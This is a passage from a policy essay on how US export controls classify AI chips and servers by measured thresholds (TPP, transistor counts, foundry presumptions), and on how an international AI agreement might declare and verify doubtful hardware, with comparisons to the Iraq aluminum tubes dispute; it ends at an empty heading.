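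One exception lets a seller notify the Bureau of Industry and Security of a planned export to China instead of applying for a license, provided the chip is not designed or marketed for data centers. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) requires the notice to include the chip's total processing performance and performance density, along with a data sheet or other document showing what the chip was designed for and how the maker markets it. The bureau tells the seller within 25 days whether the exception applies.

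This test of purpose is easier to apply than the one in the nuclear lists, because chip makers advertise their products publicly. But it still depends on the maker's purpose, and a buyer can put gaming cards in a data center.

Nvidia later released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its density of about 7.7 would bring it under paragraph a.2, but the entry excludes it only because Nvidia neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. If Nvidia sold the same chip as a data-center card, it would need a license to ship it to China.

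### The H200, the MI325X and the rule of January 2026

The H200 and AMD's MI325X are data-center chips far above the 4,800 threshold, so nobody disputes that 3A090 covers them. The question is how officials should decide whether to license their export. Before 2026, the bureau reviewed requests to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips that have both a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. By the makers' stated bandwidths, the H200 meets both conditions easily, with a TPP 25 percent below the limit and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X also meets both, with a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, but its TPP of 20,918 is only 0.4 percent below the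 limit. AMD's rounded figure of 1.3 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second gives a TPP of 20,800. Nvidia's newer B200 meets neither condition, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

The bureau named the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, so it probably chose the limits to include them. AMD did not design the MI325X around these limits, since the chip had already been on sale for more than a year. The limits seem to express a policy decision about two existing products as numbers that also apply to equivalent chips.

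Passing both tests does not entitle anyone to a license. The applicant also has to certify that:

- the chip was on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and US customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the export;
- making chips for China will not use factory capacity needed for US customers;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
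- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a distributor wanted to ship the same H200 to Shanghai from a third country, the presumption of denial would still apply.

The bureau described the new policy as a way to protect US leadership in AI while keeping officials' discretion over each sale. The policy is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier reasoning about thresholds. In 2023 the bureau tightened the rules because chips around the 4,800 level could train advanced models, and in 2026 it opened the way to selling chips more than four times as powerful. AI hardware had advanced between those years, so the newer chips were further from the frontier than their TPP suggests. TPP measures only a chip's speed, so officials still have to judge how fast a chip they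 should let another country buy.

### How a server takes its classification from its chips

Entry 4A090 covers a computer if any chip inside it meets the limits in 3A090. To classify a server with two ordinary processors and eight H200s, the exporter first has to establish that it is a general-purpose computer, then check each chip. One H200, with a TPP of 15,832, is enough to bring the server under the entry. The exporter does not use the combined TPP of all eight H200s, which is 126,656.

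This approach produces some odd comparisons.

| Computer | Highest TPP of one chip | Combined TPP of the AI chips | Under 4A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H200s | 15,832 | 126,656 | Yes |
| Desktop computer with one RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 5,285 | Yes |
| Server with eight H20s | 2,368 | 18,944 | No |
| Server with eight RTX 4090 Ds | About 4,700 | About 37,600 | No |

The server with eight H20s has more combined TPP than a single H200 and more than three times as much as the gaming computer, but only the gaming computer comes under the entry. The last row follows from another note in 3A090. If a chip is excluded because it is not for data centers, the exporter also leaves it out when classifying the computer that contains it. A data center could fill its racks with such computers without bringing them under 4A090, though end-use rules would still apply.

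An industry commenter objected in 2022 that the entry was too broad because a single listed chip could bring an otherwise civilian product under control. The commenter wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt such products unless the builder had installed the chip to avoid a license. The bureau refused because the exemption would let buyers get around the chip entry by ordering the chips inside computers. The bureau has the better argument for AI servers, whose value lies mostly in their chips and whose owners can take the chips out, but its argument is weaker for a machine in which the chip does a minor job.

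The bureau dealt with some of those cases by defining "computer" narrowly, so that DNA sequencers, network security appliances, routers and switches do not count as computers for this entry. To classify such a product, the exporter should ignore the AI chip inside and ask what the product is. That requires a judgment about the product's purpose, which cannot be made by measuring the chip. A machine sold as a scientific instrument but able to run any program would be hard to classify.

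Many servers also fall under other entries, such as the one for products with encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added paragraphs marked ".z" to nine entries, for products that also meet the AI limits. The first version unintentionally loosened the controls on some powerful computers, which had needed a license for almost every country but needed one for far fewer if they contained a listed AI chip. The bureau restored the older controls in April 2024.

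An older entry for powerful computers, 4A003, does add up the performance of a computer's processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted the measure it uses, Adjusted Peak Performance, to replace a formula from an earlier generation of machines. Adjusted Peak Performance counts calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matter for scientific simulations, but AI programs mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Eight H20s are good at running AI models but would score no more than about 7 trillion weighted calculations per second, against a limit that was rising from 29 to 70 trillion in 2023. Eight H200s would score above 70 trillion.

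Since November 2026 the bureau has also used combined TPP to control what data centers offer Chinese companies remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the limit is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 758 H200 chips.

### What a measured threshold can settle

The CIA ran spin tests to check whether Iraq's tubes could work in centrifuges, but an H200 needs no comparable test because it performs AI calculations as soon as somebody installs it. TPP also measures something directly relevant to those calculations. A chip with twice the TPP of another usually trains models faster, whereas a tube that far exceeded the aluminum entry's limits was not necessarily a better centrifuge part.

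TPP is a less reliable guide to suitability when chips differ in other ways. The RTX 4090 has more than twice the H20's TPP but only a quarter of its memory and memory bandwidth. The 70-gigabyte model in the earlier example fits on one H20 but needs at least three RTX 4090s, which also lack the H20's fast links between chips. A data center running large models would therefore have good reason to prefer the H20, which the entry does not cover.

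The bureau could add memory bandwidth to 3A090, as it did to the license policy in January 2026. Each added condition would close one gap but make the entry harder to apply. If a chip had to meet every condition to be covered, makers could avoid the entry by designing a chip that failed just one, as Nvidia did in 2022 by reducing link speed. Covering chips that exceed any one limit would prevent this but would also cover more ordinary products.

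Officials can't tell from these numbers what a buyer intends to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts this and treats it as a reason for using thresholds. In its 2023 rule, the bureau argued that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military had made it much harder to identify purely civilian sales. If officials can't reliably separate military buyers from civilian ones, they can at least limit the power of the chips that either group receives.

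Companies and others who commented on the rules objected that such limits also stop harmless sales. One warned that they would restrict sales of consumer technology worldwide and alienate allies. Another expected foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid American parts, and a third thought smaller firms would refuse lawful sales because they could not understand the rules. The bureau answered that it had kept the controls as focused as possible and had simplified the calculation. The RTX 4090 supports the companies' complaint, since the entry covers it even when the buyer only wants to play games. But judging each buyer's purpose instead would require the kind of evidence that US agencies disagreed about for two years over a shipment of tubes.

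Another dispute concerns chips designed to fall just below the threshold. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a cutoff to let China do AI work, she would control it "the very next day". In her view, a product like the H20 defeated the purpose of the rule. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's guidelines. A company that has spent years and large sums on a product has a reasonable interest in stable limits, and one purpose of a numerical limit is to let sellers know in advance what they may sell.

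Both positions are partly right. The 2023 thresholds forced Nvidia to give up about 85 percent of the H100's TPP in the H20, so they achieved much of what they were written to do. They did not limit the properties that made the chip good at running models, because the formula did not include them. The H20's closeness to the thresholds shows that Nvidia knew the rule, but not what any buyer wanted the chip for. A tube that falls just outside the limits could do so by coincidence, since the American 70 mm rocket is decades older than the list that narrowly excludes it.

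The figures also depend on the maker. The entry defines a chip's peak rate as the maximum "theoretically possible", but the exporter may assume that this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its literature. That rate rises with the clock speed the maker specifies, which for AMD's MI325X is 2,100 megahertz. At 2,109 megahertz, the same chip would have a TPP just above 21,000 and would no longer qualify for case-by-case review. The theoretical peak is even harder to determine for programmable chips, whose owners can rearrange the circuits. A commenter pointed out in 2022 that such a chip has no calculating ability until someone configures it.

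The chip entry's reference to the theoretical maximum could work like the words "capable of" in the aluminum entry and cover a chip that its maker has slowed down. For that to happen, officials would have to check whether a buyer could restore the speed, rather than rely on the maker's claim. The January 2026 rule partly addresses this problem by requiring applicants to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch or earlier shipments, and by requiring an independent US laboratory to test samples before the chips leave the country.

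## Who has to prove what a chip is

An exporter can test an H200 against the TPP limits because Nvidia publishes the figures, but a factory that makes a chip for a little-known customer may have no figures it can trust. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this by adding a presumption to the chip entry. Factories that make advanced logic chips must now assume that each chip is an AI chip for data centers, and therefore covered, until an accepted party vouches for it.

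### What a contract chipmaker can see

Many companies that design advanced chips own no factory. They send a design file to a contract chipmaker, or foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. The foundry or a separate packaging company then cuts the wafers into dies and seals one or more dies in a package, sometimes with memory beside them. The chip entry's limits apply to the combined TPP of every processing unit in the finished circuit, so a die under the limits when it leaves the foundry can end up in a package that is over them.

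The bureau acknowledges that it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the design file, which is essentially a drawing of the shapes the foundry has to make on each layer. The foundry's contract may also forbid it to analyze a customer's confidential files. TSMC warned investors in its *2024 Annual Report* that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits" what it can know about who uses the final products and for what.

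The customer knows the chip's TPP, but one buying for a banned company has a strong reason to misstate it. Under guidance from October 2023, foundries were supposed to make further inquiries about any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used with AI processors. The bureau later found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the entry's limits. The guidance gave foundries no way to check what customers said about those chips.

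### The dies that reached Huawei

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for China's Huawei without a license. In the autumn of 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC then suspended shipments to another customer, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). Two people familiar with the US investigation said that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor (Cao, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, 2025). Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

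A year later TechInsights concluded that TSMC had also made the dies in samples of Huawei's next processor, the 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). By some estimates, Sophgo obtained millions of dies for Huawei. The reported penalty for TSMC was $1 billion or more. For comparison, the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei.

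How much TSMC should have noticed is debatable. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* grants that a foundry cannot tell from a design who first developed it or who will use it. But it argues that this design should have made TSMC suspicious, because it had tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. That is partly hindsight, since a chip of that size could fall below the 50 billion in the guidance. Still, TSMC could have estimated the number of transistors without trusting Sophgo.

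The bureau wrote in January 2025, without naming the case, that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical". It said it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

### The presumption of January 2025

Foundries and packaging companies had to comply with the new rule from January 31, 2025. They apply it in three steps:

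1. The company checks how the chip was made. The rule concerns logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if the foundry used a 16/14-nanometer manufacturing process or a more advanced one, or built the chip with non-planar transistors.
2. If the chip fits that description, the company must presume that it falls under paragraph a of entry 3A090 and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centers, which rules out the entry's exemption for other chips.
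3. The company looks for one of three ways to overcome the presumption. If none is available, it must follow all the license requirements for a paragraph a chip.

| Way out | Who attests | What they attest to |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized company designed the chip | The designer | TPP and performance density, for example in a data sheet |
| The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | The foundry | The number of transistors in the finished package |
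| A packaging company on the bureau's approved list packages the chip | The packaging company | The number of transistors in the finished package |

The finished package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The January 2025 text has no higher figure for 2028, so read literally, the limit drops back to 30 billion for that year. Under another paragraph, companies are to presume that chips "below" the limits are covered, although the bureau's explanation has "exceeding". Both look like drafting mistakes, but they are awkward in a rule meant to give factories a clear limit.

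Approved designers are companies that US officials have vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Boeing. Authorized designers have not been through that review. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country the United States treats as an export-control partner, and cannot have a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry passes this information to the bureau with a list of the chips it sold them.

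The quarterly report includes a form with 21 questions about the designer, such as whether the company lacks a website, is ordering more than its size would suggest, or is paying above the market price. The CIA also treated the quantity and price of Iraq's tubes as signs that they were for centrifuges. Under the foundry rule, a foundry that gets a suspicious answer must investigate further before it ships anything, but the answer does not determine what the chip is.

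The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies. A distributor reselling a finished chip still classifies it by its TPP, density and market.

### Why the bureau preferred node and transistor count

A foundry knows which manufacturing process, or node, it used to make a chip, the area of the die, and how many transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. It can find out how many dies share a package by doing the packaging itself or asking the company that does. The bureau called such measures "verifiable technical metrics" and thought they would work better than TPP, which a foundry usually has to get from the customer.

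Both are parameter tests, but they measure something other than what the entry limits, so they can wrongly catch a chip or wrongly clear one. Apple's M2 Max, a laptop processor, is far below the TPP threshold but has 67 billion transistors, more than twice the transistor limit, so a factory could not clear it by counting them. Because Apple is an approved designer, its data sheet is enough. An unknown company with a similar chip would need a license or a place on the list.

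A small AI chip could also fall under the transistor limit. Nvidia says the H100, which has the same processor die as the H200, has 80 billion transistors. Its TPP is 15,832, or about 198 per billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,700, well above the 4,800 threshold. The bureau considered it "very unlikely" that a chip under the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of the chips customers order, but a chip like this one would still meet the entry even though the foundry had overcome the presumption. The transistor count therefore can't replace a foundry's other checks on its customers.

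### A chip that is presumed covered and then cleared

Suppose a small company that is neither approved nor authorized designs a chip for network switches and has a foundry in Taiwan make it. The foundry uses a process far more advanced than 16 nanometers, so it must start by treating the switch chip as an AI chip for data centers.

The foundry packages the chip in Taiwan, which lets it use the second way out. The rule offers a quick estimate:

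approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimeter × die area in square millimeters

If the process can fit 100 million transistors per square millimeter and the die measures 340 square millimeters, the estimate is 34 billion transistors. That is over the limit of 30 billion, so the presumption stands for now. But the estimate assumes that the designer packed the whole die as tightly as the process allows, and real designs seldom do. For close cases, the rule lets the foundry count the transistors in the design file with standard software. If the foundry finds 24 billion, it can attest that the package is under the limit, and the presumption no longer applies.

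The design file is still useful, because counting the transistors in it is much easier than predicting the chip's performance from it. If the package held two of these dies, the total would be 48 billion transistors and the foundry could not clear it. If the foundry shipped the single-die version in 2027 without high-bandwidth memory, the quick estimate of 34 billion would be enough to clear it.

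### How the ways out changed in 2026

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer would keep it after April 13, 2026, only if it had applied to become an approved designer, and then for no more than 180 days from the application. On April 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, 2026. The bureau wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications, and it expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

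The 180-day limit puts the risk of a slow review on the applicant. A designer that applied on December 31, 2026, would lose its authorized status in late June 2027 if officials had not decided by then, even if it had done nothing wrong.

The interim rule of November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is a larger change. It reduces "the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in places where advanced AI chips can't be sent without a license. The bureau wanted to oversee companies from those places that have their chips made in third countries. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places that require a license, because of the risk of diversion.

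Designers located in the affected countries, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, cannot use either of the two routes that depend on counting transistors. They can rely only on approved or authorized status, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean trade daily ETNews. If the designer of the switch chip were based in Malaysia, the foundry's count of 24 billion transistors would no longer clear the same chip.

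Chinese designers are worse off because the January 2025 rule bars companies headquartered in China from becoming approved or authorized. A transistor count by the foundry or packager was therefore the only way to clear their chips. On those terms, they can no longer overcome the presumption against them, and a foundry needs a license to ship them even an advanced phone chip with a few billion transistors.

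### An open presumption and an unstated one

In 2002, US intelligence analysts also in effect presumed that Iraq had a nuclear program unless someone proved otherwise. But no document specified what proof would be enough or who could provide it, and analysts could dismiss evidence that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story.

The foundry rule also starts by assuming the worst, and it gives an unvetted customer's word no more weight than the CIA gave Iraq's. But a foundry can read in advance which chips the presumption applies to and what will overcome it. If the foundry finds 24 billion transistors, officials cannot dismiss the low count by arguing that a smuggler would have arranged it. They can change the rule for later shipments, but they have to publish the change.

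The rule also lets someone other than the interested customer provide the evidence. The nearest equivalent in Iraq was the IAEA, but US officials never agreed beforehand that a particular finding by its inspectors would settle what the tubes were for.

Foundries have a financial interest in the result, because they earn money from the chips they clear. TSMC, whose dies reached Huawei, is on the list of approved packaging companies. But the bureau is relying on TSMC to count transistors accurately, which requires less trust than relying on it to recognize a front company. The threat of a $1 billion penalty also gives a foundry a strong reason to count honestly.

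The November rule brings the presumption closer to that of 2002 in one respect, because for some designers a correct measurement no longer counts. The bureau's reason is that an honest count at the factory may not reveal the problem if several small dies can later be combined or a foreign company hides the true buyer. But officials are now using a concern about the customer's identity and intentions to decide how a factory must classify a chip.

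### The cost of each mistake

Whether a presumption is sensible depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. A foundry may hold back an ordinary chip or release a covered one to a buyer who should not have it. Leaving aside the cost of checking, holding a chip back is the better choice when

chance that the chip is covered and headed for such a buyer > cost of a needless hold ÷ (cost of a needless hold + cost of a wrongful release)

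If a wrongful release does 50 times as much harm as a needless hold, the foundry should hold any chip whose release has more than a one in 51 chance (about 2 percent) of being wrongful. The factor of 50 is invented, but a large one is plausible because a needless hold delays or loses a sale, while nobody can recall millions of dies once they are in Huawei's processors.

The same reasoning does not support the presumption made against Iraq in 2002. The consequence of wrongly assuming the worst then was a war, and waiting was less dangerous than it might have been because inspectors were already in the country.

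The ways a chip can be cleared also affect the balance. When a foundry can clear an ordinary chip by multiplying two numbers, a needless hold is short and does little harm. Without that option, the same mistake does more harm, since the designer has to wait for a license or for officials to approve it.

In comments on the earlier chip rules, companies often asked for more detailed guidance on how to check that a chip was below the limits, and the bureau presented the foundry rule as its answer. The bureau recognized that the presumption could catch a "substantial number" of low-risk sales and said it had provided ways to overcome it for that reason. Most of the foundries' revenue came from places whose designers could qualify as authorized, so most trade could continue without licenses. The bureau required foundries to do the reporting because only a few of them can make such chips, while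 there are far more designers.

Its estimates of the burden are low. It expected 375 more license applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, which would take 385 hours in all, or about 14 minutes each. Those hours cover only paperwork, not the orders a designer loses while it waits or the cost of changing foundries or packagers to use one of the ways out.

Approval is hardest for new companies. When officials chose the first approved designers, they considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up cannot have. Applicants must also agree to let US officials inspect their sites. A rejected company can apply again, and the rejection does not create a new license requirement, but until the company is approved, its chips must qualify another way or have a license.

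According to the ETNews report, smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the two counting options. ETNews expects the November rule to also hurt South Korean firms, including Samsung's foundry business. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and their attestations no longer help customers from the affected countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised foundries, designers and packagers to consider filing objections. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but the restrictions took effect on the day it published them.

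## Settling doubtful chips and servers in an AI agreement

An export list specifies which goods sellers need a license to export. An international agreement to limit AI development would need a different list, specifying the hardware each country must declare so that other countries can check it.

No such agreement existed in early December 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but they reached no binding agreement on AI (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). By late November they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The United States and nine partners signed a declaration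 in November on protecting AI supply chains. It provides for five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*).

A method for classifying doubtful hardware therefore still has to be designed. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the two countries would need more research and testing to find practical ways to check each other.

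### How published proposals define the hardware

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a full set of definitions in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. Their draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which is a test of design purpose. It adds that the term may include hardware made for other uses if owners can effectively repurpose it, which is a test of capability. A later annex would have to make the definition precise.

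Scher and colleagues avoid relying on that definition because they see no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips. They measure groups of chips instead, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit:

H100-equivalents = combined TPP of the chips ÷ 15,824

A country must declare any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to be declared.

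The limit of 16 is based on how long training would take. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval for training runs above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps, and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold.

Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip groups with their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and would update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. The draft also assumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, which removes one argument about intended use.

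Other proposals leave more undecided. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only four set numerical thresholds. Three of those regulate computing speed. One begins at 16 H100s, another at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, and the third at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. The same server room could therefore be well above one proposal's threshold and far below another's. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips from their analysis and leave dispute resolution to later work.

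*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only operations with thousands of high-end chips, partly because a much lower threshold might intrude on consumer hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists the questions an agreement would have to answer, including what makes a chip relevant to AI and whether consumer graphics chips need an exemption. Aarne and Petrie say the answers depend on the agreement's goals and the technology of the time.

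### A procedure for doubtful items

A workable procedure would require countries to declare hardware based on measured limits, regardless of any argument about its purpose. Evidence about use would then help inspectors decide how closely to monitor the hardware, and whether a missing declaration was probably a mistake or an evasion.

The proposals already contain parts of such a procedure. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that firms document every transfer of components along the chip supply chain. The table separates the parts taken from proposals from those based only on the tubes case.

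| Step | Support from the tubes case | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Declare hardware on its measured properties, whatever its use | Iraq's 1996 declaration told inspectors about its rocket tubes years before the dispute | Scher and colleagues |
| Test a sample | The old tubes' alloy went untested until 2003, and the CIA kept DOE out of its spin tests | Inference, though US rules require a similar test for some exports |
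| Compare the item with its stated ordinary use on the same properties | The CIA's table had no column for the rocket | Inference |
| Inspect design and purchase records | The IAEA matched Iraqi committee papers with requests sent to suppliers | Purchase records: Scher and Thiergart. Using design records to judge purpose: inference |
| Send what remains to a standing technical panel that publishes dissents | The US agencies' joint nuclear committee gave no ruling, and later papers left out the dissents | A technical body: Scher and colleagues. Published dissents: inference |

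Three hard cases show how the steps would work. The first is a set of servers filled with RTX 4090 gaming cards. The second is a hypothetical accelerator slowed by its firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. The third is the H20, a chip that is weak at arithmetic but has fast memory.

| Hardware | Combined TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Over a limit in the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
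| Six servers with 48 RTX 4090s | 253,680 | 16.03 | 1,152 GB | Yes, on TPP |
| 60 slowed accelerators, as delivered | 237,360 | 15 | 1,200 GB | No |
| The same 60 at full speed | 949,440 | 60 | 1,200 GB | Yes, on TPP |
| Two servers with 16 H20s | 37,888 | 2.4 | 1,536 GB | Yes, on memory |

### Servers filled with gaming cards

Suppose a film studio keeps the six servers in one room and uses them to render animation. The studio would still have to declare them, even if it said that Nvidia designed the cards for games. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor any chips above the limit if somebody could configure them for AI. The Iraqi precedent supports this, because declaring the old rocket tubes did not mean admitting they were for centrifuges.

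The studio is over the limit by only 0.2 percent, and only if the count uses the faster of the RTX 4090's two 16-bit speeds. At the slower speed, its 48 cards would count as about eight H100-equivalents. Unlike the US rules, the draft's formula does not specify which speed to use. The parties should agree on one before a dispute arises, while neither knows which would favor it.

Inspectors could easily test the studio's cards by buying the same model in a shop, measuring it in their own laboratory, and checking that the studio's match. They would also count the cards and measure the connections between servers.

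Inspectors would mainly compare those connections with the ones in ordinary use. A studio can render each frame separately, so its servers exchange little data. Servers that train one model together exchange results constantly and need much faster links. If the studio's network is slow, the servers fit rendering better than training. A very fast network would be a reason to look further, but as with the tubes' tolerances, inspectors would first need to know how often film studios buy such networks, which they might want for moving large video files.

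Invoices, rendering licenses and job logs could then support the studio's account. Unless they contradicted it, the panel would have nothing to decide. The studio would stay on the register and might receive only occasional visits.

This result is a problem for the draft's limit, which Scher and colleagues expect to spare hobbyists because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But 48 RTX 4090s would have cost about $77,000 at the card's launch price of $1,599. A gaming arena with 48 computers, each containing one of these cards, would also meet the definition, because the draft counts chips in the same place as a group. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and the RTX 4090 is at the strong end of that range, with a third of an H100's TPP.

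An exemption for gaming cards would spare the arena, but it would also let a data center fill its racks with them. US rules already allow this for cards below a certain speed. A short declaration form for gaming venues would be safer. It would burden some harmless businesses, but much less than moving their computers into a monitored facility.

If the studio moved three of the servers to another office, neither site would exceed the limit. But the draft forbids splitting up chips "to evade this requirement", so inspectors would again have to judge intent, even though the list itself uses measurements. The studio's lease and staffing records would probably be better evidence of why it moved the servers than the cards would.

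### An accelerator that its firmware slows down

The 60 hypothetical accelerators each have circuits as fast as an H100's but only 20 GB of memory. Their firmware limits them to a quarter of full speed, so as delivered they count as 15 H100-equivalents and stay under both limits. Without the restriction, they would count as 60 and could reach the draft's threshold for banned training runs in about six and a half months of continuous work.

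The draft refers to "effective computing capacity" without defining "effective", so a country could count either the reduced speed or the full speed. The suppliers' aluminum entry covered soft tubes because a buyer could harden them after delivery. By the same reasoning, a declaration should give both speeds, and the agreement should count the full speed if the owner can realistically restore it.

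"Realistically" would need a definition too, or it could cover even DOE's idea of melting the tubes down. An agreement could count any speed that a competent team can restore within, say, six months without making a new chip. If the maker has permanently cut the connections to part of the circuit, the agreement would use the lower speed.

An ordinary speed test would only confirm the figure on the label, so the useful test is to let specialists try to remove the restriction. Firmware limits can fail through simple mistakes, as when Nvidia released a driver in 2021 that removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its gaming cards. Even if the specialists failed, someone with more time or inside knowledge might succeed.

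Both sides should agree in advance on how long the specialists have and what counts as success, and both should receive every result. For the spin tests, the CIA and DOE neither agreed on such terms in advance nor shared every result.

The comparison with ordinary use may not settle much. Chip makers often sell the same design at several speeds, because some circuits are faulty or to charge different prices, so slowed chips are common even where no treaty applies. The purchase of exactly 60, like the H20's closeness to the US thresholds, suggests knowledge of the limit but not a plan to break it.

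Records could be more informative. Inspectors would want to know who holds the signing key, the secret code needed to authorize new firmware for the chip. They would also compare prices, because a buyer who paid nearly the full-speed price for quarter-speed chips may have expected to recover the missing speed. Price was also good evidence in the German trial over centrifuge scoops.

To check the maker's drawings, inspectors would have to establish that the chip was built from them. This would mean matching a scan of the chip's layout with its design files, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. If the specialists and the records left real doubt about the lock, the panel would have to decide whether to count 15 or 60. Until then, the country should declare 60. Under the draft, the owner of a large data center could generally leave its chips in place, so an overcount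 would lead to some extra monitoring, while an undercount could hide a prohibited training run.

### A chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic

If only TPP counted, a country could put 106 H20s in one building without declaring any. The draft's memory limit reduces that to 13.

MIRI's researchers also published a version without a memory limit, *Article II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions are otherwise nearly the same, but two eight-chip H20 servers would belong on the register only under the one with the limit. Counting memory as well as computing power is the better choice, but memory size is only a rough substitute for memory speed. Thirteen H20s have about the same total memory bandwidth as 16 H100s. If a maker produced the H20 with half the memory and the same bandwidth, a country could keep 26 of them off the register, with nearly twice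 the bandwidth of 16 H100s.

A sample test should therefore measure memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Inspectors would then compare the results with what the owner says the hardware is used for, such as answering customers' questions with an existing chatbot. The H20 suits that work very well, but the same two servers would need about seven weeks of training to reach even the level at which the draft requires approval.

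The label "inference chip" can still mislead, because inference, or running a trained model, is also part of some training. In reinforcement learning, a common way of improving a finished model, the model produces many answers and learns from those that score well. Producing the answers is inference, so fast memory helps with that part of the training. The draft bans such further training above 10²³ FLOP. An inspector should therefore compare the H20 with its owner's actual work. Classifying it as harmless because people call it an inference chip would repeat the mistake of the analysts who judged the tubes against American rockets.

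The owner's logs would be the main record. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies record how many hours each type of chip spends on each type of work, then weight the chips so that the hours can be added. An hour on an H20 would count as 0.15 of an hour on an H100 if the chips were weighted by TPP, but as 1.2 hours, eight times as much, if they were weighted by memory bandwidth. They think thorough auditing could keep the error in such accounts to about 6 percent, but for a company that mainly uses H20s, the choice of weight would matter far more.

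If engineers agreed on all the measurements, the only remaining question would be whether the definition should include memory bandwidth. The panel should rule on the chip under the current text and separately recommend a change, rather than stretch the wording to cover a chip it dislikes. Redefining the aluminum entry to fit each side's suspicions about Iraq's tubes would not have helped.

### What the panel would need

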